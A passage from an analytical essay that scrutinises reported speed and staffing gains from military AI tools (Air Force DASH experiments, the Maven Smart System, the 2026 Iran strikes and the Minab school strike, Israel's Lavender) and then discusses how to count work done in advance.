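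This order probably favours the tools. By the final run, the crews had practised on similar problems for up to two weeks, so they might have become faster without any AI. The Air Force could have measured the practice effect by having crews work through the last few scenarios both with and without the tools, in random order.

The first experiment, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in a given situation. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold when crews used the tools, with about as many errors as people made without them. The sevenfold figure is for the crew and software together, so it presumably includes some of the time people spent considering the software's suggestions.

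### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the tools had to match available weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times faster:

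- Staff took 960 seconds for 3 plans, or 320 seconds per plan.
- Software took 8 seconds for 10 plans, or 0.8 seconds per plan.
- 320 / 0.8 = 400.

The 400-fold figure compares plans produced per second. A commander waiting for a set of plans to choose from would get it after 8 seconds instead of 960, which is 120 times sooner. The 400 is higher because it also counts the software's seven extra plans. The commander saves just under 16 minutes. If the software became twice as fast, both ratios would double, but the commander would save only four more seconds.

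Other accounts of the same experiment give different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Applied to General Claude's 16 minutes, that would be one minute rather than eight seconds. The longer time might be an average that includes slower tools, or might include some human work. One of the battle managers put the baseline at about 10 minutes, which would reduce the 120-fold gain to 75-fold.

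AI tools can also produce more suggestions than people can use. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who looked at each for five seconds would need 25 minutes for one problem, longer than the staff took to write three plans. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the officer could start with the best ones, but would probably not read most of the others.

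Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The commander of the squadron that hosted the experiments said some of these errors arose because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. Officially, the software was about as accurate as people. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90%.

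General Claude expected that people would have to check the plans and make the decision for the foreseeable future. If a check takes two minutes per plan, checking all ten of the software's plans would take 20 minutes, and the staff's three plans would be ready first if they needed no check. If an officer checked only the software's top three, those would be ready after 6 minutes 8 seconds. That is 2.6 times as fast as the staff, or 3.6 times if the staff's plans need the same check.

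### The best tool against the typical person

DASH-3, held in September 2025, involved more complicated plans that combined air, sea, space and cyber forces. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software could produce these plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

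Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster". Compared with 19 minutes, that could mean 1.9 minutes (90% less time) or 10 minutes (90% more speed). Neither matches "under one minute", which is more than 94% less time. The mismatch is odd because an "up to" figure should be the best case.

The viability figures may matter more than the speed, because a commander has less to correct when most of the plans are viable. However, they compare the best tool (97%) with people in general (48%). Six companies and one military team took part, and picking the winner after the test adds some luck to its score. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, the best of the seven would score about 91% on average. Luck can't explain the whole gap, but the best human crew would probably also have scored above 48%. The Air Force could have tested the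 winning tool again on new problems, or published the average for all the tools and the score of the best crew.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that the organisers had also deliberately put the human participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data that crews know from their jobs. It was therefore a realistic test of how people handle an unfamiliar problem under pressure in a war, but a poor measure of how well they plan routine missions.

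Both sides received about 20 pages of documents in advance, including spreadsheets of weapons data. People forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained everything. But before timing began, the company behind the 97% result had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat at least part of that work whenever the guidance or the data changed.

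### Checking, approval and action

Ohlund said that none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. Writing plans was also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff arrive at a plan they can carry out. If the steps ran one after another and took equal time, writing plans instantly would make the whole sequence only 1.08 times faster. The real steps surely differ in length, but the Air Force did not publish times for the other 12.

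It also published no times for a commander's approval or for carrying out a plan. One DASH-3 participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If an officer still had to finish those plans, producing a usable plan took longer than the software alone did.

A follow-up experiment in May 2026, called MASH, came closer to measuring a whole task. It combined three tools that identified what needed a response, matched forces to it and wrote plans. Captain Adam Sochia said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, but completed five or six in that time with the tools. This is one participant's account, given while the Air Force was still analysing the data, and some of the improvement may have come from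 the week of practice.

| Experiment | What the figure covers | Reported or implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decisions by a crew with the tools | 7 times |
| DASH-2 | Plans written by software | 120 times for the first set, 400 times per plan |
| DASH-3 | Plans written by software | At least 19 times |
| MASH | Whole tasks by a crew with the tools | 5 to 6 times |

The speed gains are much smaller when the figure includes people's work. The experiments tested different tasks, which may explain part of the difference, but Amdahl's formula predicts the same pattern. Later results may not show how much the tasks contributed. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that software tracked each run of a DASH experiment in July 2026, but gives no speed or accuracy figures.

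### Twenty people and two thousand

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2020 and used them to develop the Maven Smart System. This software combines data from many sources, uses AI to mark possible targets and helps staff send proposals to the people who must approve them. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplies the main interface.

The best-known claim about the exercises comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the report, the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

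The claim is about labour. If performance was the same, the corps needed a hundredth of the staff but did not necessarily decide any sooner.

The study was meant to find out how the Army and its contractors had managed to build the system. Probasco wrote that the details of the software and its use were not the focus, and that publishing them would be inappropriate because the system was in operation. The research team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. These methods are suitable for learning how a project overcame bureaucratic obstacles, but they can't establish how much labour the software saved.

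The comparison has no footnote. Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean time per target, number of targets or accuracy. The report gives no task volume, timings or error rates for either group. The corps shared data from the system with the researchers, so the claim may be based on measurements. But the corps was a partner in the project, and many of the people interviewed had helped build the software or had used it.

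Even if the two cells performed equally well, their headcounts may cover different work. The 2003 cell operated in a real war, and its 2,000 people may have included several shifts and staff who gathered and interpreted intelligence for others. Scarlet Dragon ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and the 20 people were those in the corps's targeting cell. Engineers from the software companies worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and at least 21 companies helped develop the system. It is unclear whether the 20 included any of the engineers.

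Correcting for such differences could greatly reduce the gain without eliminating it. If 1,500 of the 2,000 people did work that the exercise did not require or that people outside the cell performed, the comparison would be 500 to 20, still a 25-fold reduction. The reduction would fall to fivefold only if the correction removed 1,900 people.

The baseline was also 20 years old. Networks, sensors and ordinary software improved between 2003 and 2023, so even a cell without AI would probably have needed fewer people by 2023. A comparison with the same corps using modern software but no AI would show more clearly what the AI contributed.

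The claim has since changed in retelling. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (Artificial Bureaucracy, 2026) describes the 2,000 as the people who worked on targeting "for the entire theater" and adds that the 20 soldiers handled the same volume of work. Probasco attributed the 2,000 to one cell and did not mention volume. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the original passage accurately but calls it the most striking public measure of the system's productivity gains. It offers no additional measurements to support the claim, so it does not make the claim more certain.

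The Army may have better figures. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether they met software milestones, and he would have needed some kind of measurement to do so. The Pentagon has been less rigorous in its wider effort to connect its command systems. CSIS cites an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal programmes, which found that the Pentagon had yet to set concrete goals for that effort and track progress towards them.

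### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco also reported that Army leaders hoped to use the system to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. These would include decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, but some coverage left out the dismissals. Military Times, for example, summarised the goal as a team of 20 or fewer being able to "identify and strike 1,000 targets per hour". If the team dismissed 900 of the 1,000 targets, it would strike at most 100.

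Baker calculated that meeting the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would require the team to complete one every 3.6 seconds on average. If 20 people worked in parallel, each would make 50 decisions an hour and have an average of 72 seconds to work on each one.

Twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time in an hour, which they could divide unequally among the 1,000 cases. If they dismissed 900 obvious cases in 20 seconds each, they would have nine minutes for each of the remaining 100. But the calculation assumes that everyone makes decisions all the time and that each decision needs only one person. If two people had to consider every case, each would have an average of 36 seconds per case. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000, he or she would have 3.6 seconds for each, which, like Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, would be too short to read a file.

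More time would help only if people used it to find mistakes. Baker argues that they sometimes did so during delays in earlier targeting, and cites John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre in the 2003 war. British officers there worked more cautiously than their American colleagues, and the shifts they led had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British also had stricter rules about what they could attack, so this does not prove that working more slowly prevented mistakes. But it is a reason to compare error rates as well as speed or staffing, especially when the 2003 operation is the baseline.

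A shorter time reported from Scarlet Dragon covers only part of the process. In August 2024 a general from the corps said a "target pass" now took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. In a conference speech reported by MeriTalk (2024), the general said the exercise was originally meant to use AI to identify potential targets and then pass them digitally to the unit that would fire. If the minute covers only the digital handover, it leaves out the time people spent deciding whether the target was correct.

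### Savings from joining the data

The Maven Smart System probably saves a lot of work, even if the hundredfold figure is unreliable. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had previously required "about eight or nine systems", with people moving information between them by hand. CSIS reports that analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts the same information on one screen.

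Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project behind the system, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By Amdahl's formula, software that analysed the data instantly would have made their work 1.03 times faster. Gathering the data ten times faster would have made it 7.9 times faster. On these figures, most of the possible saving was in data integration, the work of bringing information from separate systems together in a usable form.

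Cukor's estimate of 97% for data collection also casts some doubt on the hundredfold reduction. Even if collecting the data took no time, the remaining 3% would limit the speedup to about 33 times. To reach 100, analysis would also have had to become three times faster, unless the two headcounts covered different work. But the 97% was a rough figure from an interview, not a time study. If the true share was 99%, instant data collection alone could make the work 100 times faster.

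AI may also have contributed more than this calculation suggests, because it can examine images that nobody would otherwise have looked at. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Most of those images would go unreviewed without software, so the software increases how much gets examined rather than how fast people work. CSIS also cites an anonymous official who credited computer vision, AI that recognises objects in images, with a tenfold increase in targeting speed. That estimate may include some of the benefit of having the data in one place.

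The corps could run an exercise to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of putting all the data on one screen. Probasco reports that soldiers sometimes switched off the algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling, so the rest of the system can evidently work without them. The corps could switch image recognition on and off at random, keep all the data on one screen, and compare staff hours and errors to measure what the AI added. A third set of runs with the old, separate systems would show how much came from joining the data.

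## The 2026 Iran strikes: target lists prepared before the war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that the Army had used in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike those targets and calls the number a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. These decisions led to action, unlike the plans in an exercise, so a count of strikes measures the end of the pipeline. The start is harder to date because the United States had been listing targets in Iran for decades. One entry on the list was out of date, and missiles hit a school.

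### Tenfold compared with what

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the count two days into the war (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). In his prepared remarks, he credited "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" and did not mention AI.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said on 11 March that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds and helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He did not say how many strikes depended on the tools. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, separately reported that Maven was among the tools used. But in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she said of the thousand targets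 that this "doesn't have to be because of AI".

The tenfold figure seems to rest on a baseline of about 100 targets a day. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which relays an extract from Manson's book, attributes the numbers to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military. The officials said US forces went from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 after Maven gained language models. CSIS, citing the book, reports that an unnamed official at the agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed on top of the tenfold one, which would make targeting 50 times as fast overall.

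These numbers can't all describe strikes. According to Klare, Maven gained its language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024, so both improvements were available on the first day of the war. US forces struck a little over 1,000 targets that day, not 5,000. Perhaps 5,000 is the number of targets that staff could process in a day, while aircraft and missiles limited how many US forces could hit. In that case, the extra fivefold gain sped up a stage that was no longer the bottleneck.

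The opening of the 2003 Iraq war suggests a much smaller improvement. Coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, which may attack several targets or none. *Shock and Awe Begins* (2003) quotes General Richard Myers, who then held Caine's post, as expecting to hit "several hundred targets" over the coming hours. The Nigerian magazine Tell reported that Cooper described the first day in Iran as nearly double the scale of the 2003 campaign. If Cooper meant targets, a force without Maven hit more than 500 in a day in 2003, and the increase since then was nearly twofold.

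The lower baseline may be right for an ordinary day in a smaller campaign. But Central Command opened this war with two aircraft carriers and more than 200 fighter jets, so it would have hit more targets than on an ordinary day whatever software it used. The planners of 2003 may also have needed far more people, in which case Maven mainly saved labour.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes the opposite view and calls the first day's tempo "unachievable by humans alone". It says the United States had never carried out precision strikes at this rate. That may be true, but people who had years to prepare a target list would not have needed to work at the speed of the strikes.

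### From database to strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the planning process, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. The process starts when a commander asks for options for a particular scenario. Intelligence staff maintain a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. The table adds details from Forecast International's *AI in Iran* and Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

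| Stage | Who does it | When, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Target database and no-strike list | Intelligence staff | Over years or decades |
| Matching weapons to targets | Weapons specialist | During planning |
| Legal advice | Military lawyer | During planning |
| War plan | Strategy and plans staff | Months or years ahead |
| Daily orders to units | Operations staff | Up to two days ahead |
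| Last check of the targets | Human reviewers | 24 to 48 hours ahead |

Maven can shorten several of these stages. It suggests and ranks targets and proposes weapons, and Albergotti reports that it condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. But a commander can choose from the database in minutes only because other people have already filled it, much as the bank computes its credit scores each night before it needs them.

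President Trump gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on 27 February, and the attack on 1,000 targets began 9 hours and 37 minutes later. Measuring only from the order would understate the preparation time, because Caine's account includes another 30 days, during which ships, aircraft and thousands of troops moved into the region. Planners could work on the target list while a carrier group crossed the Atlantic. Finishing the list a week early would not have brought the war forward, because the ships would still have been at sea.

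Maven could have affected the timing of the strikes if they had to wait for work on the target list, and there is some evidence that they did. According to a summary of a Bloomberg investigation in Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Faster software may have allowed a larger first day of strikes than staff could otherwise have prepared at short notice. The public accounts don't give the number of targets that planners added or rechecked in those days.

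### Fixed targets and moving ones

The military calls a target deliberate if planners choose it in advance, as they would a headquarters or a naval base. Dynamic targeting is for targets that move or turn up during the fighting, such as a missile launcher on a truck. Former military officials told Albergotti that AI is mostly designed to help find unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones the military has already identified.

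Saving 15 minutes matters much more for a moving target than for a fixed one. Suppose a launcher fires and drives away 30 minutes later, and the nearest aircraft needs 12 minutes to reach it. The staff have 18 minutes to identify the launcher, choose a weapon and get approval. They miss the launcher if those steps take 25 minutes, but they can hit it if software cuts the time to 10. The same saving makes no difference when the target is a naval base that has been in the database for ten years and planners have scheduled the strike for Saturday morning.

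In the first days of the war, Cooper described continuous dynamic targeting of Iran's remaining mobile launchers. These strikes would be the best evidence of how much AI contributed to speed. Central Command would need to publish the time from first sighting to strike for each launcher it hit, and also report the launchers that got away. AI's contribution to speed can't be measured from a total that combines launchers and naval bases.

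Some later reports have blurred this difference. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". CSIS had written only that Maven helped to strike those targets, which could mean that Maven matched weapons to sites chosen years earlier. Defense One and Forecast International both report that Claude does not directly recommend targets and mainly makes the other parts of Maven easier to use.

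### How much of the list was ready

No public source gives the share of the first day's targets that planners had prepared before the war. The closest figure comes from Caine, who said about 57 hours into the war that strikes had "neutralized hundreds of pre-planned targets". "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and the figure covers more than the first day. It may also count strikes by only some of the weapons involved.

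The number of targets prepared before the war could change what the tenfold claim means. If planners prepared 900 of the 1,000 targets in advance, the military found about 100 new ones on the first day, roughly the daily number officials gave for the time before Maven. If planners prepared only 200, the military found about 800 that day, which would be a remarkable achievement for people and software together.

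The pace of later strikes is a clue. Caine gave the first-day count, Israel National News quoted Cooper giving the second, and Klare cites a White House statement for the last.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 480 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 340 |

After the first day, the average fell to about 320 a day. Maven did not become three times slower overnight, so something else must explain most of the drop. Planners may have used a large stock of prepared targets in the first attack and then had to find more. But the drop could also have occurred because Central Command had massed its forces for a surprise attack and crews could not keep up the first day's pace for weeks.

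*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". The shortage is surprising if staff could produce thousands of valid new targets a day, although a country has only so many military sites for software to find.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Output at one stage was a poor guide to the final result, as it was for the software developers who wrote far more code but published only slightly more releases.

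### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. US cruise missiles hit the school during lessons on the first morning of the war. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, also puts the toll at at least 157, and other counts reach 175 or higher.

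The school building had once been part of the base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Bloomberg found that the walls separating the school from the base were apparently complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2026, the target data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied to Central Command still listed the building as military.

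An analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder, which relays this from the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors had warned of long-standing faults.

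Old imagery does not fully explain the error. *The New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the playground was already visible from space. Unless the imagery was too coarse to show the playground, the people who reviewed the target probably trusted the label and did not look closely.

A stored entry saves the time of investigating a site again, but somebody has to spend part of that time checking whether the entry is still true. If each check took an analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 analysts. That is about the time between the president's order and the first strike, and the planners had at least the 30 days of the build-up. Half an hour is only a guess, but even a brief search might have revealed the school, which had been online for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

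Software could have made this check faster too. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such systems can flag old data and prompt people to get newer images. Albergotti describes a weaker arrangement, in which reviewers who notice an anomaly can send the target for computer-vision analysis. That analysis compares images pixel by pixel, but it will not catch an entry that looks normal to every reviewer, because no one will request it. It is unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab.

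### Human error, tempo or process

According to Klare, officials told *The New York Times* in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and called it "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agreed and argued that AI might have spotted the changes that people missed. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The wrong entry for Minab was about a decade old, so Maven did not create it.

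Defense One gives more weight to speed, arguing that Maven let staff move from a list to a strike faster than they could confirm what was on the list. Feldstein likewise told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target. But staff had reviewed the building several times before the war, apparently with more time, and had not corrected its entry. Forecast International makes nearly the same argument as Defense One but concedes that it is somewhat speculative.

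In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) blames the process for choosing targets. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people under the previous administration to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions. Crootof cites research that traced half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification, the kind of mistake those people were supposed to prevent. Just Security points out that US doctrine already requires targeting officers to check that data are current and forbids them to simply accept an inherited label. A military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same outdated label would have had no reason to object.

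There were other chances to catch the mistake. The military has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Two Israeli officials said nobody had cross-checked this target with Israel's army, according to a *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

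The explanations are compatible. An analyst or a database manager failed to correct an entry, nothing in the process ensured that anyone would notice, and the tempo left less time for someone to catch the error by chance. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) combines them, arguing that AI amplifies existing failures. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day will hit about ten wrong places before anyone can learn from the first. At 100 targets a day, it would hit about one and might then stop to check the remaining entries.

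Investigators could find out how much the tempo mattered by taking a random sample of the first day's targets, looking up how long reviewers had spent on each, and having new analysts check every entry against current images. If outdated entries were as common among targets that had received a long review as among those that had received a short one, slowing down would not have helped much without better data. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools make them better or worse.

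### What the investigation has found so far

The Pentagon had not published its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November 2026. The known details come from officials who spoke to journalists. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the strike. In May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

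Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on officials involved in the unpublished review, attributed a larger role to AI than the March reports had. According to EconoTimes, these officials said that the school's site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

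According to Erfan's summary, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. If so, they had dropped a check because they thought the software was doing it, and part of the time saved came from skipping that check. Erfan also reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

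Erfan's article lists overreliance on AI as one of three causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts, though its headline says that the Pentagon blames AI. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This suggests that the check was technically possible earlier, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

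Officials told Bloomberg in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Until it is released, outsiders cannot compare the time staff spent on the Minab entry with the time they spent on the rest of the list.

### Gaza and Somalia

Israel has used software to add people and buildings to its target lists during a war, so much of the work behind those lists was recent. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that they used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. That is 730 times the earlier rate of target production. Kochavi said the forces attacked about half of those targets.

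In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One described spending about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack, mostly to make sure the person was a man. At that speed, a single officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The officers also said a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list.

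Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about what to call the system, as when Cigna denied that its claims software was an algorithm. Records of how long analysts spent on each person and which other sources they opened would help settle whether they examined each target independently. The army has not published such records.

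Information about a person also goes out of date much faster than information about a building. *+972* reported that hours sometimes passed between an alert that a suspect had come home and the bombing of the house, and that sometimes the suspect had left by then but the family was still there. A list entry that is a few hours old can therefore be as wrong as the ten-year-old one in Minab.

These speed figures do not show whether AI makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of early US use of Maven in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven's introduction, but the timing alone does not show that the AI caused the increase.

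## How to count work done in advance

When a speed figure relies on work done in advance, such as the target lists for Iran or the bank's nightly credit scores, we need to consider both how soon an answer comes after someone asks for it and how much work it took. Preparation can shorten the wait without reducing the work. It sometimes adds work, as when the bank's computers score thousands of businesses that never apply for a loan.

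### Sharing the preparation among decisions

The full work behind a decision includes a share of the preparation:

full work per decision = work at the time of decision + (preparation + upkeep) / number of prepared items used

Suppose an office spends 20,000 hours preparing 5,000 files. Staff later use 1,000 of them, once each, and take 0.1 hours (six minutes) to reach a decision from a file. Leaving upkeep aside for now, the total work per decision is 0.1 + 20,000 / 1,000 = 20.1 hours. The office can correctly report that decisions take six minutes, but the total labour per decision is 201 times that.

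If staff had prepared only the files they needed, each decision would have taken 4.1 hours of work, about a fifth of the actual amount. The extra work cut the wait from at least four hours to six minutes, which may be worthwhile in an emergency but not for a bakery loan.

Reuse changes the result. If staff can use a file more than once, the number to divide by is the number of uses:

| Uses of the 5,000 files | Preparation per use | Full work per decision |
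|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 h | 20.1 h |
| 5,000 | 4 h | 4.1 h |
| 20,000 | 1 h | 1.1 h |
| 200,000 | 0.1 h | 0.2 h |

Computer scientists call this sharing "amortisation". *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) gives it as the main reason for translating a set of logical statements once, in advance, into a form that allows quick answers to many later queries.

The baseline should also include work done in advance. Suppose preparing a file takes 20 hours, and staff without AI then take 2 hours to decide from it. If a new tool cuts those 2 hours to 0.1, the decision stage becomes 20 times faster, but the total work falls only from 22 hours to 20.1. The saving is 1.9 hours whether or not preparation is counted, because preparation takes the same time with and without the tool. An evaluator can leave it out when reporting the hours saved, but not when reporting how many times less work a decision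 takes.

It would be unfair to compare a tool that starts with a prepared file to staff who start from nothing. The staff would need 4 hours to prepare the file and 2 to decide, so a tool that takes 6 minutes would look 60 times faster. The prepared file accounts for a factor of 3, and the tool accounts for the remaining factor of 20.

Whether to count past preparation also depends on the choice at hand. A manager can ignore the 20,000 hours when deciding whether to open an existing file, since they're already spent, but not when deciding whether to prepare another 5,000 files. Some preparation would happen anyway. Employers keep payroll records whether or not a mortgage lender imports them, so the lender only needs to count the work of setting up and running the import.

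### How prepared answers lose accuracy

If a stored fact has a 2% chance of changing each year, the chance that it stays the same for ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82%. About 18% of ten-year-old entries would then be out of date, unless someone has updated them.

Some information goes out of date much faster. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites research in which about 20% of medical recommendations were out of date within three years. At that rate, roughly 7% a year, more than half would be out of date after ten years.

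Finding the outdated entries can take a lot of work. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* describes a search for new evidence on four Spanish guidelines after about four to five years, which returned 39,136 references. In a sample of 113 recommendations, the researchers found 69 references that mattered and 25 recommendations that potentially needed an update. They also had to search for evidence on the other 88, because nobody knew in advance which recommendations were outdated.

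An organisation can check all its files at fixed intervals, or check each file only when someone is about to use it. Suppose a check takes half an hour per file. Checking all 5,000 files every year for ten years takes 25,000 hours, which is more than it took to prepare them. If staff use 1,000 files in that time, the full work rises to 45.1 hours per decision. Checking only those 1,000 files, at the time of use, takes 500 hours, and the full work is 20.6 hours per decision. But each answer then takes 36 minutes instead of six. A bank can usually wait that long, and so can military planners when the target is a building.

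A third option is to watch for signs of change. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes how NICE, which issues health guidance in England, continuously monitored its COVID-19 recommendations and updated them when something triggered a review. This suits facts that change quickly, but somebody has to keep watching even when nothing changes, and those hours also count as upkeep.

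An answer prepared in advance can be less accurate than one worked out when needed, even before it goes out of date. *The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 2013) compares two designs for a program that recommends whether to treat a patient. The program can calculate the probability of disease when the patient arrives, or it can look up the right action in a table that covers every combination of findings. With 10 yes-or-no findings the table has 1,024 entries, and with 30 it has more than a billion. To keep the table small, designers usually leave out some findings, which makes the recommendations less accurate.

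Heckerman and colleagues weigh this loss against the harm from delay and the cost of computer memory, over the whole time the program is in use. The table is more attractive when delay is dangerous, as with a possible heart attack. Their equations have no term for the work of filling the table, so an organisation that pays people to do it would have to add one.

### Free precomputation in cryptography

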